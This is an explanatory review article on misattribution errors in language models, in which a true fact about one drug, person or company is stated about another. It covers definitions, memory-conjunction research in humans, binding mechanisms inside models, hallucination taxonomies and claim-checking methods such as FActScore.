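# Misattribution errors in language models: true facts attached to the wrong entity

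## What a misattribution error is and how it differs from fabrication

A misattribution error occurs when a language model states a fact that is true of one drug, person, court case or company as if it were true of another. It is a kind of hallucination, the term researchers use for the false statements that models sometimes write in the same fluent prose as true ones. The term tends to bring to mind fabrication, in which the model invents something, such as a court case that no court ever heard or a drug that nobody makes. In a misattribution error, both the fact and the thing the model attaches it to are real, so a reader who checks only for inventions will not find the error.

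The sentence "metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine" is false. Metoprolol is a beta blocker prescribed for high blood pressure, angina and heart failure. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label for Toprol-XL, a brand of metoprolol, the liver breaks down most of the drug, and less than 5% of an oral dose comes out unchanged in the urine. The kidneys excrete the rest as metabolites, the products of the breakdown. The sentence becomes true if metformin, a diabetes drug, replaces metoprolol. According to the FDA label for Glumetza, a brand of metformin, the drug is excreted unchanged in the urine, the liver does not metabolize it, and nobody has identified any metabolites in humans. The difference matters for treatment. According to the labels, patients with severe kidney impairment should not take metformin, while patients with chronic kidney failure do not need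 a lower dose of metoprolol.

A fabrication can invent either the property or the entity. "The spleen turns metoprolol into velorinic acid" names an acid that doesn't exist, so the sentence couldn't be true of any drug. "Nadoprexol is excreted unchanged in the urine" gives a real property to a drug that doesn't exist. A reader who searches for velorinic acid or nadoprexol finds nothing, which is a warning. In a misattribution error, the property and the drug are both real, but the property belongs to another drug. A reader who searches for "excreted unchanged in the urine" finds a genuine drug label and has to notice that it is for a different drug.

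### The definition

A simple fact has a subject, a relation and a value, which we can write as $(s, r, v)$. In the metformin example, the subject is metformin, the relation is how the drug leaves the body, and the value is "unchanged in the urine". As a first attempt at a definition, we can say that a model that outputs $(s, r, v)$ makes a misattribution error if $s$ exists, $(s, r, v)$ is false, and $(s', r, v)$ is true for some other subject $s'$.

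This is far too loose, since almost any value is true of somebody. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birth year and guesses 1936 instead of 1941. Millions of people were born in 1936, so the guess would count as a misattribution error, as would nearly every wrong city, profession or price. Only the few values that nothing in the world has, like velorinic acid, would count as fabrications, and the distinction would be useless.

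What is missing is a condition on the true subject. It has to be identifiable, meaning that some link ties it to the named subject apart from the value itself. Four links qualify. The true subject may be a namesake, it may have a similar name, it may belong to the same class (another beta blocker, say), or it may appear in the documents that the model had to work from. With $N(s)$ for the set of entities that have one of these links to $s$, the definition becomes:

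$(s, r, v)$ is false, and $(s', r, v)$ is true for some $s'$ in $N(s)$.

Linking two entities through a shared class needs some care, because a class can be arbitrarily wide. If "people" is a class, a guessed birth year counts as a misattribution error whenever someone else was born that year. The case for calling something a misattribution error is stronger when the class is small and the value is rare. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the example of a model crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. This is a clear case because the credit usually goes to one man, Alexander Graham Bell, an American inventor of the same period. A wrong birth year usually can't be classed as a misattribution error unless it belongs to a namesake or appears in a document the model was given.

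A false sentence can also have more than one possible true subject. Atenolol is a beta blocker like metoprolol, but according to its label, AstraZeneca's *TENORMIN (atenolol) tablet*, it differs from metoprolol in that the liver metabolizes little or none of it and the kidneys clear most of what the body absorbs. The label likens atenolol to nadolol, another beta blocker, in this respect. The false sentence about metoprolol therefore has at least three possible true subjects, metformin, which has a similar name, and atenolol and nadolol, which belong to the same class. We can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model confused metoprolol with one of these drugs, and if so which one, or made a guess that happened to fit.

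The definition classifies outputs whatever their cause, so it applies whether or not the model had the right answer available. The metoprolol sentence could be either of the two kinds of error that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates: errors that persist through every change of prompt and sampling settings, and errors on questions that the same model gets right in another wording.

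The identifiability condition is easiest to apply when the model worked from a known set of records. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) study agents, language models that search and use tools before they answer. A shopping agent, for instance, may open several product pages and then recommend one product, which they call the anchor. A claim about the anchor is a "cross-entity misattribution" if the evidence the agent saw for the anchor does not support it but the evidence for some other entity does. It is a "pure hallucination" if its value has no identifiable source in the session and contradicts nothing the agent saw about the anchor.

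Zhu and colleagues test whether a claim is supported, while the definition above requires it to be false. If only another jacket's page mentions machine washing, the claim that the chosen jacket is machine-washable is unsupported but may well be true. They also have a category for values that come from the user. If a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket and the agent calls its choice waterproof without evidence, the value came from the request rather than from another product, so this is not a misattribution error as defined here. A wrong price that contradicts the anchor's own page and matches no other source is a fabrication, and they label it as one.

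### The common forms

The error takes five common forms.

- Merged namesakes. Several people share a name, and the model writes one life out of their several lives. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had the open model Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley. It gave a birth year of 1936 and a death in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, the death to a Dick Hanley from American football. A paragraph on John Hemming in the same study opens with the historian and explorer of that name, and draws its schooling and its Oxford physics degree from the pages of two other John Hemmings.
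- Swapped similar names. Metformin's route out of the body turns up under metoprolol.
- Properties borrowed within a class. Atenolol's route out of the body turns up under metoprolol, because both are beta blockers and much else that is true of one is true of the other.
- Reversed roles in one event. One company buys another, and the model names the target as the buyer. Both companies are real and so is the takeover, but each company has the other's part in it.
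- Values carried over from another retrieved record. An agent looks up two phone plans, recommends one, and quotes the data allowance of the other.

These forms overlap. Beta blockers share the ending "-olol", so confusing two of them is both a swap of similar names and a borrowing within a class. If the model's input included both drug labels, the error may also be a value carried over from one label to the other.

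When people share a name, the named subject of a sentence is the person a reader would take the sentence to describe. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one man and false of another, and a reader needs the surrounding paragraph to tell which one is meant. Chiang and Lee count how many individuals a reader with no prior knowledge would find in the paragraph. Their Hanley paragraph reads as the life of one man, so everything in it attaches to him. Another of their examples describes two men called Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and a Pennsylvania politician. A reader can tell who did what, so the shared name causes no mix-up.

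### Boundary cases

Terminology is most confusing for quotations credited to the wrong person. In the classification of hallucinations by Li and colleagues, "misattribution" means giving a quotation or a piece of information the wrong source, while blending separate facts is called "conflation of facts". The definition above covers such a quotation if an identifiable person did say the words, since "she said it" is then false of the person credited and true of someone else. If nobody said them, the quotation is a fabrication, even though the person credited is real.

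A real citation that does not support its sentence is usually not a misattribution error. Suppose a model writes that metformin is excreted unchanged, and cites the metoprolol label. The sentence is still true of metformin, so the model has not attached a fact to the wrong drug. But if the text makes a claim about the cited document itself, such as "This case held that the contract was void," and a different, identifiable case held it, the model has made a misattribution error. Good citations do not rule out the error. As Chiang and Lee point out, a text can have perfect citations and still be non-factual, because each source may support its own sentence while the sources describe different people.

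A model can also make a true statement that it should not have made. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, imagine a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model summarizing the essay "corrects" this and describes a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is true of Confucius, so it does not give him another person's properties. But it misreports the essay, and a teacher who relied on it would never learn of the student's mistake. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the standard terms for this contrast: factuality is correctness about the world, and faithfulness is adherence to the input. Misattribution errors are failures of factuality. Many are also unfaithful, as when an agent misreports the phone plan whose record it has just read.

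### Conjunction errors in human memory

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied a similar mistake in people, which they call a memory conjunction error. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) illustrates it with a man who meets a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and later calls one of them "Mr. Rosecrest".

In one of their experiments, 48 students memorized 24 two-syllable nonsense words and then tried to pick out the words they had studied from a list of 18. Six words on the list combined syllables from two different studied words, and another six combined a studied syllable with an unseen one. The students wrongly accepted a third of the recombined words, slightly more than three times the rate for words with an unseen syllable. When the experimenters warned a new group of 24 about the recombined words, the rate fell to 19%, but the ratio stayed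 above three to one. Recall showed the same pattern. After studying sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear", 13 of 24 students produced sentences that combined nouns from two different originals, whereas the whole group used an unstudied noun only three times. Two students reversed the order of the right nouns, much as a model may reverse the buyer and target in an acquisition.

A recombined word resembles a misattribution error because every part is genuine and only the combination is new. A word with an unseen syllable is closer to fabrication. More recent experiments use ordinary words. In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) showed people SNOWMAN and SANDCASTLE and tested whether they later "remembered" SANDMAN. They connect older adults' greater susceptibility with a decline in memory for the associations between features,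 while memory for the features themselves holds up relatively well. Devitt et al. (2015) describe people recombining details from separate remembered events in the same way, which is closer to a misattributed fact than a mixture of syllables is. These studies show that parts and their pairing can fail separately in human memory, but they are not evidence about how language models go wrong.

The conjunction fallacy is a mistake about probability and, despite its name, is unrelated to misattribution, since it doesn't involve attaching a fact about one person to another. People commit it when they judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although two things together can never be more probable than either one alone.

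### Basic terms and the three views

An atomic claim is a short sentence that carries one piece of information. Checkers split a longer text into atomic claims so they can verify each one separately. "Metoprolol, a beta blocker, is excreted unchanged in the urine" yields a true claim about the drug's class and a false one about its elimination. A text's factual precision is the share of its atomic claims that the evidence supports, which is one half in this example. Entity linking means deciding which real entity a name in a text refers to, such as which Dick Hanley is meant. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes from documents that a search has fetched. The model wrote the Hanley biography this way. Chiang and Lee gave it five Wikipedia passages for each name, and a search on a shared name can easily return passages about several people.

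There are three competing views of the error. The first explains misattribution as a failure of binding inside the model, which doesn't keep each property joined to the entity it belongs to. The second treats it as an ordinary factual error. On this view, the metoprolol sentence is false, as the drug's label shows, and a checker that goes through the atomic claims one by one will catch it. The third attributes the error to ambiguous names, with Dick Hanley as the typical case and entity linking as the solution. Neither of the last two views accounts for both examples. "Metoprolol" is not an ambiguous name, so entity linking has nothing to resolve, and checking claims one by one can miss the error in the Hanley biography because every atomic claim is supported by some Dick Hanley's page.

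## The view that misattribution is a failure to bind facts to entities

On the binding view, a model that has correctly learned how metformin and metoprolol each leave the body can still attach metformin's property to metoprolol's name and write that metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine. Teaching the model more pharmacology would not prevent the error, because it has already learned the relevant facts.

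Support for this view comes from research on human vision, on models that read images, and on how language models track entities in a text and recall what they learned in training. These researchers seldom argue against the other two views by name, and most don't discuss misattribution errors. Each paper supports only one step of the argument.

### Illusory conjunctions in people and in vision-language models

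The idea of binding comes from psychology. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people have to attend to objects one at a time when only a combination of features, such as color and shape, distinguishes them. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) explain in *The eye that binds* that, on this theory, an object's features are "unbound" until attention reaches it, and can change places with those of another object.

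Treisman and Schmidt observed such exchanges in 1982. When they flashed a display of blue As and red Bs, viewers often reported a red A or a blue B. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, these reports are more common than reports of a feature that was never on the screen, such as a green A. Poor perception alone would not obviously explain why the mistakes favor colors and letters that were there. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory* describes a similar mistake in short-term memory, the "swap error", in which people asked to reproduce the orientation of one remembered item give the orientation of another.

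Not everyone accepts that illusory conjunctions reveal a separate binding step. In one of Treisman and Schmidt's tasks, viewers had to identify black digits on either side of three colored letters before they reported the letters. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues that this is too much to do at once. The experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was hard but possible, and at that difficulty people make the most obvious kinds of error, which include swapping colors. The same doubt applies to language models. A high rate of swapped properties shows that the parts survived but doesn't explain why the pairing failed.

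Vision-language models make comparable errors. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, by asking whether a target was present in images with between 4 and 50 distractors. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, however many circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that no single feature identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

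Crowding alone doesn't explain this, since the models had no trouble with 50 red circles. In a second task, the models listed every object in a scene. They made the most errors when many objects shared features, as with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which a model can wrongly combine into a yellow X. Newer models still show the pattern. In *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), accuracy stayed high when a single feature identified the target, but fell as the number of objects grew when identifying it required a combination of features. In the hardest condition, models made errors on up to 79% of trials where the target was present.

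Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside the models. A model could have a separate internal code for each combination, such as "red square" or "red circle", and so have nothing to mix up. Or it could reuse one code for "red" and one for "square", which lets it handle combinations it has never seen but requires it to keep track of which codes go together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarities between internal codes matched the pattern expected from reuse (a correlation of 0.93) better than the pattern expected from separate codes (0.63). During a search, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. When the researchers trained models to write down each object's coordinates in turn before answering, the binding errors disappeared. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual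 symbolic mechanisms*, also trace binding errors to a fault in the spatial indices that such models use to keep objects apart.

These results don't show that binding failures explain hallucination in general. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, compared how well models answered questions about positions, colors, counts and parts in each of 200 images with how often they were wrong about whether an object was there. The correlation was about −0.05 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.09). Reporting an object that isn't in the image is closer to fabrication than to misattribution, so the result is compatible with the two being separate failures. But each image came with only a few questions, so the scores were noisy, and that noise could hide a weak correlation.

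### Binding within a text

A language model faces the same problem when a text describes several people. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use the example of a text that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To say where Bob lives, a model needs the two capitals, which it learned in training, and the pairing of Bob with his country, which it can only get from the text. It has to carry that pairing in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in a text.

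Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the hidden states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms identify the person or country, and the $b$ terms are the tags. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

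If this is right, swapping only the tags should make the model swap Alice's and Bob's cities. The researchers estimated the average difference between the two countries' tags from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's hidden state and subtracted it from the second's. Before the change, LLaMA-30b gave the right answer for 99% of the people in first position and 100% of those in second. Afterwards it was right for 0% and 3%, and nearly always gave the other person's city. When the researchers also swapped the people's tags, the two changes canceled out and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

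This is the clearest demonstration that a model can have the right entities and facts but pair them wrongly, since the intervention left the names and countries unchanged. But the researchers caused the error, so the experiment doesn't show whether it happens without interference. Another result suggests how it could. When the researchers moved the two pairs' tags closer together in the smaller LLaMA-13b until they were nearly the same, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the score expected from choosing between the two cities at random.

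Two pairs are easy to keep apart, but an agent comparing products may have twenty records to track, and whether it can keep them apart then depends largely on what the tags consist of. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that one part of a model's internal activity mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that this information affects which attribute the model retrieves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that order becomes an unreliable guide in long lists. They gave models 20 clauses such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and a question about one of them. They then replaced the model's hidden state at the end of the question with one from a different list, which they had built so that each possible retrieval mechanism would lead to a different answer.

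They found three mechanisms. The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in, say, the seventh clause. The lexical mechanism retrieves the item that goes with the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer, and models need it for questions such as "Who loves ale?", because "Ann" comes before "ale" and a model's hidden state at a word can only draw on earlier words. The researchers describe the score of the candidate answer in clause $i$ as a sum:

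$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms pick out. The lexical and reflexive terms each support a single clause. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighboring clauses, and the curve is widest in the middle of the list. The formula reproduced the answer probabilities of the model gemma-2-2b with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with only the positional term, confined to a single clause, scored 0.44.

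At the start and end of the list, position almost entirely determined the model's answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the one that position indicated. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of filler between the clauses, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

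This suggests that when a model takes a value from the wrong record, that record should often be a neighbor of the right one, and that records in the middle of a long input should be affected most. But the experiment doesn't measure how often these errors happen. The wrong answers appeared after the researchers had made the three mechanisms conflict. In ordinary use the mechanisms agree, and the two precise ones compensate for the imprecise one.

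### Binding in what a model has learned

A model that writes the metoprolol sentence from memory has no drug labels in its context, so it must draw on facts stored during training. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish this kind of recall from the binding they studied. The binding view therefore needs a second mechanism that can attach one entity's fact to another entity during recall.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) offers an early candidate mechanism. It examines how the model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and traces the answer to attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads draw on "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others draw on "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever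 the subject. Italy scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score. Other heads do both, and the model's feed-forward layers also raise the scores of answers of the right kind.

Wrong answers normally receive some support in this process. The heads that respond to the subject also "misfire", as Chughtai and colleagues put it. For example, one of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The contributions usually still add up to the right answer. But if the subject's contribution is too weak, the relation's contribution could decide the outcome, and the model would give a value that fits the question but belongs to a different entity.

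That last step is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues weren't studying errors. They kept only the prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. It's also debatable whether such an error would be a failure of binding. The subject's contribution may be weak because the model barely learned the fact, in which case the problem is missing knowledge.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, did study errors. They trained small single-layer models on invented facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject had up to 16 relations, and each relation matched every subject with a different value from a shared pool. The researchers prove that a model can store all the facts of $N$ subjects and $R$ relations if it represents each subject by a vector of length

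$$d = 6R\log N + 1.$$

In their construction, a subject's vector encodes all its values, one block per relation, and a small network selects the block for the relation being queried. Trained models worked in much the same way. The researchers froze a trained network and rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode a new set of random facts. The network could retrieve many of these facts without retraining, because it had learned how to select values from the vectors, where the facts were stored.

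This account predicts two kinds of error when the vectors are too short to keep the codes distinct. In a gating failure, the network selects the wrong block and returns another fact about the right subject. In crowding, it returns either a value that belongs to a subject with a similar vector or a value whose code resembles that of the right value. Crowding between subjects most closely resembles misattribution. The researchers trained models with vectors too short for 16 relations and classified every mistake.

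| Vector length | Accuracy | Errors: right subject, wrong relation | Errors: value of a neighboring subject | Errors: value with a neighboring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Random wrong answers | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The result counts against a simple version of the binding view, in which facts mainly move from one entity to a similar one. Most errors gave a value that belonged to the right subject but to a different relation, as if a model asked where someone was born had named the place where that person died. This is also a binding failure, but between a value and a relation. Every wrong answer is true of some subject, because each value in this artificial world belongs to exactly one subject for each relation. But this report counts an error as misattribution only if some link makes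 the true subject identifiable, and only the roughly 3% of errors that came from a neighboring subject resemble that.

There are reasons to expect a different balance in real models. Subjects assigned random facts have little in common, whereas beta blockers share most of their properties and may well have similar vectors. Real relations also tend to have different kinds of answer, so a model is unlikely to give a profession when the answer should be a city. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out such regularities. They note that the errors in their setup resemble a language model's confusion of one capital city with another, but they leave testing whether the cause is the same to future work. The best evidence on recall so far shows that mix-ups between neighboring subjects occur at more than ten times the chance rate but still make up a small share of errors.

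### A memory-conjunction test for language models

In the memory experiments of Reinitz and colleagues, people accepted new words made from parts of words they had studied. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues ran a version of this test in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). They used hybrid models, which have two kinds of memory for a text. The attention layers keep a record for every word, and the recurrent layers keep a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. The researchers had a model read a list of 8 to 12 words, deleted one of the two memories, and asked whether a certain word had been in the list. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", for instance, they asked about "sunlight".

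With only the recurrent summary, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 32% of the recombined words. It accepted 18% of words when only their first part had been in the list, 5% when only their second part had been, and 10% when the word was unrelated to the list. With only the attention record, or with both memories, it accepted none. Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B showed the same pattern at lower rates, accepting 17% and 15% of recombined words and at most 8% of words with just one part in the list.

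The summary thus seems to retain the parts of words better than which parts belonged together. The effect isn't universal. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words but also 68% of unrelated ones, so it mostly said yes regardless of the word. In a single run, the larger Qwen3.5-27B was misled no more often by both parts together (52%) than by one part alone (50% and 52%). Even Qwen3.5-4B, working from the summary alone, recognized only 53% of the words that had been in the list.

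The researchers also warn that deleting one memory puts a model in an unnatural state. Intact models accepted at most 2% of the recombined words. The test therefore shows where pairings can get lost inside a model and that the rest of the model normally makes up for the loss.

### Missing knowledge and semantic illusions

The binding view also assumes that models often have the right fact when they give a wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, tests this. It calls an error a "confabulation" if the model stays confidently wrong through every rewording of the question, and a "semantic illusion" if at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. The second name comes from a trick question. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

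The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, none of which added hints. With ten paraphrases and instructions to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in 2% the model expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed nearly the same, at 64%. Seven existing methods based on signs of uncertainty corrected on average 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

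So for most of these errors, the model could also produce the right answer. But a single correct attempt is enough to class an error as a semantic illusion, so the classification doesn't show how firmly the model held the fact. Across the 30 paraphrases, the median rate of correct answers was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Trying more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The researchers also didn't check whether the wrong answers were true of some other entity. A model can have a fact and fail to use it for reasons unrelated to binding, so the 62% is not an estimate of how many errors are misattributions.

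### What the view predicts

If a misattribution error is a failure of binding, the model should answer correctly when asked about each entity alone. Suppose a model writes, in a comparison of several drugs, that metoprolol rather than metformin is excreted unchanged. We can ask it in separate conversations how each drug leaves the body. If both answers are right, the model had learned the facts but mismatched them while writing the comparison. If it makes the same mistake about metoprolol alone, it may never have learned the fact, or it may rely on a shortcut such as treating all drugs that end in "-olol" alike. Errors should also become more frequent as a text covers more similar entities, and rarer when the model deals with them one at a time. They did become rarer when Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to locate objects in turn.

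The prediction is strongest for facts stated in a text. For facts recalled from training, a wrong answer to an isolated question doesn't rule out a binding failure. Ravfogel and colleagues always asked about one subject at a time, and their models still sometimes gave values that belonged to neighboring subjects. A better test in such cases is whether any rewording of the question gets the right answer.

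If this view is right, the model's hidden state should also carry a sign of the error, because the right fact is still there. In the small models with vectors of length 48, the right value received 36% of the probability on average, and the same subject's other values received 34%. When those models were wrong, the right value typically ranked third out of 4,096. Facts seem to be similarly recoverable from the hidden states of large language models. Ravfogel and colleagues took facts that three pretrained models had learned and used a simple linear method to read them from the hidden state at the subject's name. The method ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

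A detector that reads hidden states could look for such traces, but a warning sign there would not prove that binding had failed. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, methods that use internal signals caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Hidden states can therefore also reveal errors for which no rewording produced the right answer.

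## The view that misattribution is an ordinary factual error that claim checking can find

"Metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine" is false because of how the body processes metoprolol. The sentence would be true of metformin, but on this view nobody needs to know that to find or correct the error. If metformin didn't exist, the sentence would still be false, and a pharmacist with the Toprol-XL label could still reject it and write the correct version.

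A separate category would also make more work for checkers. One drug label can show that the sentence is false. To show that it is a misattribution error, a checker also has to find another drug for which the claim is true, and then a link between that drug and metoprolol. Metformin, atenolol and nadolol are all candidates, but choosing between them changes neither the verdict nor the correction. The binding view may still be right about what goes wrong inside the model, which matters for building models that make fewer errors, but checkers have only the sentence to work with.

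### Where taxonomies put the error

Some classifications of hallucinations have no entry for misattribution. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) distinguish six types in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. In an entity error, one entity in a sentence is wrong, and changing it makes the whole sentence correct. The metoprolol sentence fits this type, since replacing "metoprolol" with "metformin" makes it true. A separate type, "invented", covers things that don't exist.

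Twenty students used these types to label 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors they found, and inventions made up 14.1%. The entity category is broad enough to include dates, such as a wrong birthday for the soccer player Lionel Messi, so the 48.3% isn't a rate of misattribution.

The taxonomy in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 11 types, two of which can cover misattribution. A factual recall error is a single wrong atomic fact, like the one about metoprolol. A factual inference error involves several facts, and its definition mentions confusion between individuals, periods or events. The biography that merged several men called Dick Hanley probably belongs here. Despite its name, the "fictional attribution" type covers information that is invented about real entities and that sources can't directly confirm or refute.

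The two papers disagree about which errors are hard to find. Mishra and colleagues argue that entity errors are usually evident and that a single reference is enough to correct them, whereas a fabricated entity takes thorough checking across several sources. Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they had GPT-4o plant errors in correct texts and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find and classify them. The table gives the model's F1 scores, which combine the share of its reports that were right with the share of errors it found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

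| Type of error | Test examples | F1 from the model's own knowledge | F1 with text retrieved from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 66 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 70.5 | 87.9 |

The detector often labeled recall and inference errors as correct text. The scores somewhat understate its performance, because an error it detected but misclassified didn't count as a success. Even so, it did much worse on the two types that can include misattribution than on the two types of fabrication. So even if misattribution is an ordinary factual error, errors of this kind are not easy to detect.

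Xu and colleagues blame a lack of background knowledge, especially in small models. That suggests giving the detector evidence. Doing so nearly doubled its score for inference errors but hardly changed its score for recall errors. However, their search was crude because it used the entire question and answer as a single query. Claim checking looks for evidence on each point separately.

### Checking a text claim by claim

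The best-known claim-checking method is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed for biographies. Claim checking now usually has five steps.

1. Split the text into atomic claims. A language model normally does this.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the name of the drug. FActScore has no such step, but most later methods do.
3. Fetch evidence for each claim from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or a web search.
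4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Suppose a text $y$ contains $n$ atomic claims, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the evidence supports claim number $i$ and 0 if it does not. The text's factual precision is then

$$f(y) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, computes the score the same way.

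One example is this short paragraph, checked against the Toprol-XL label: "Metoprolol is a beta blocker. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and angina. It is excreted unchanged in the urine."

| Claim after splitting | Claim after rewriting | Does the label support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol is a beta blocker. | Metoprolol is a beta blocker. | Yes |
| Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure. | Doctors prescribe metoprolol for high blood pressure. | Yes |
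| Doctors prescribe it for angina. | Doctors prescribe metoprolol for angina. | Yes |
| It is excreted unchanged in the urine. | Metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine. | No: less than 5% of an oral dose is |

Three of the four claims are supported, so $f(y) = 3/4$, or 75%. The method has found the misattribution error without any mention of metformin. The score is less informative, because a trivial error would also give 75%. Min and colleagues assume that all claims matter equally, that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, and that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

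Human checkers first assessed generated biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. The checkers could also mark a claim as irrelevant, which counted against the text. When asked for a biography of John Estes, a model instead described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The checkers marked all four claims irrelevant, so facts about the wrong man earned no credit. This example shows that the score depends on whom the text was supposed to describe, although it isn't a misattribution error, because the text gives the actor's own name.

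Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. For each claim, their program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true. The passages brought ChatGPT's judgments much closer to those of the human checkers. ChatGPT gave biographies written by an older model, InstructGPT, a score of 82.1% without passages and 47.6% with them, while the human checkers gave them 42.5%.

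The best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but such averages can hide mistakes that cancel out. Some judges made the kind of mistake they were supposed to catch when they accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even with passages to consult. A Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong association between the name and the nationality.

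### Restoring a claim's missing subject

Splitting a text can separate a claim from its subject. One of the worked examples that Min and colleagues give the splitting model is "He made his acting debut in the film", which names neither the man nor the film. FActScore takes its evidence only from the page about the person being described, so "he" is usually clear, but "the film" may not be. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it is.

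Relying on a single page causes a different problem when the subject is clear. FActScore rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the Wikipedia page of the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't support it, although the film's own page does.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks that the claim is relevant, and then runs several Google searches for evidence. Rewriting is more important when the search covers the whole web, because a pronoun such as "he" could match many more people.

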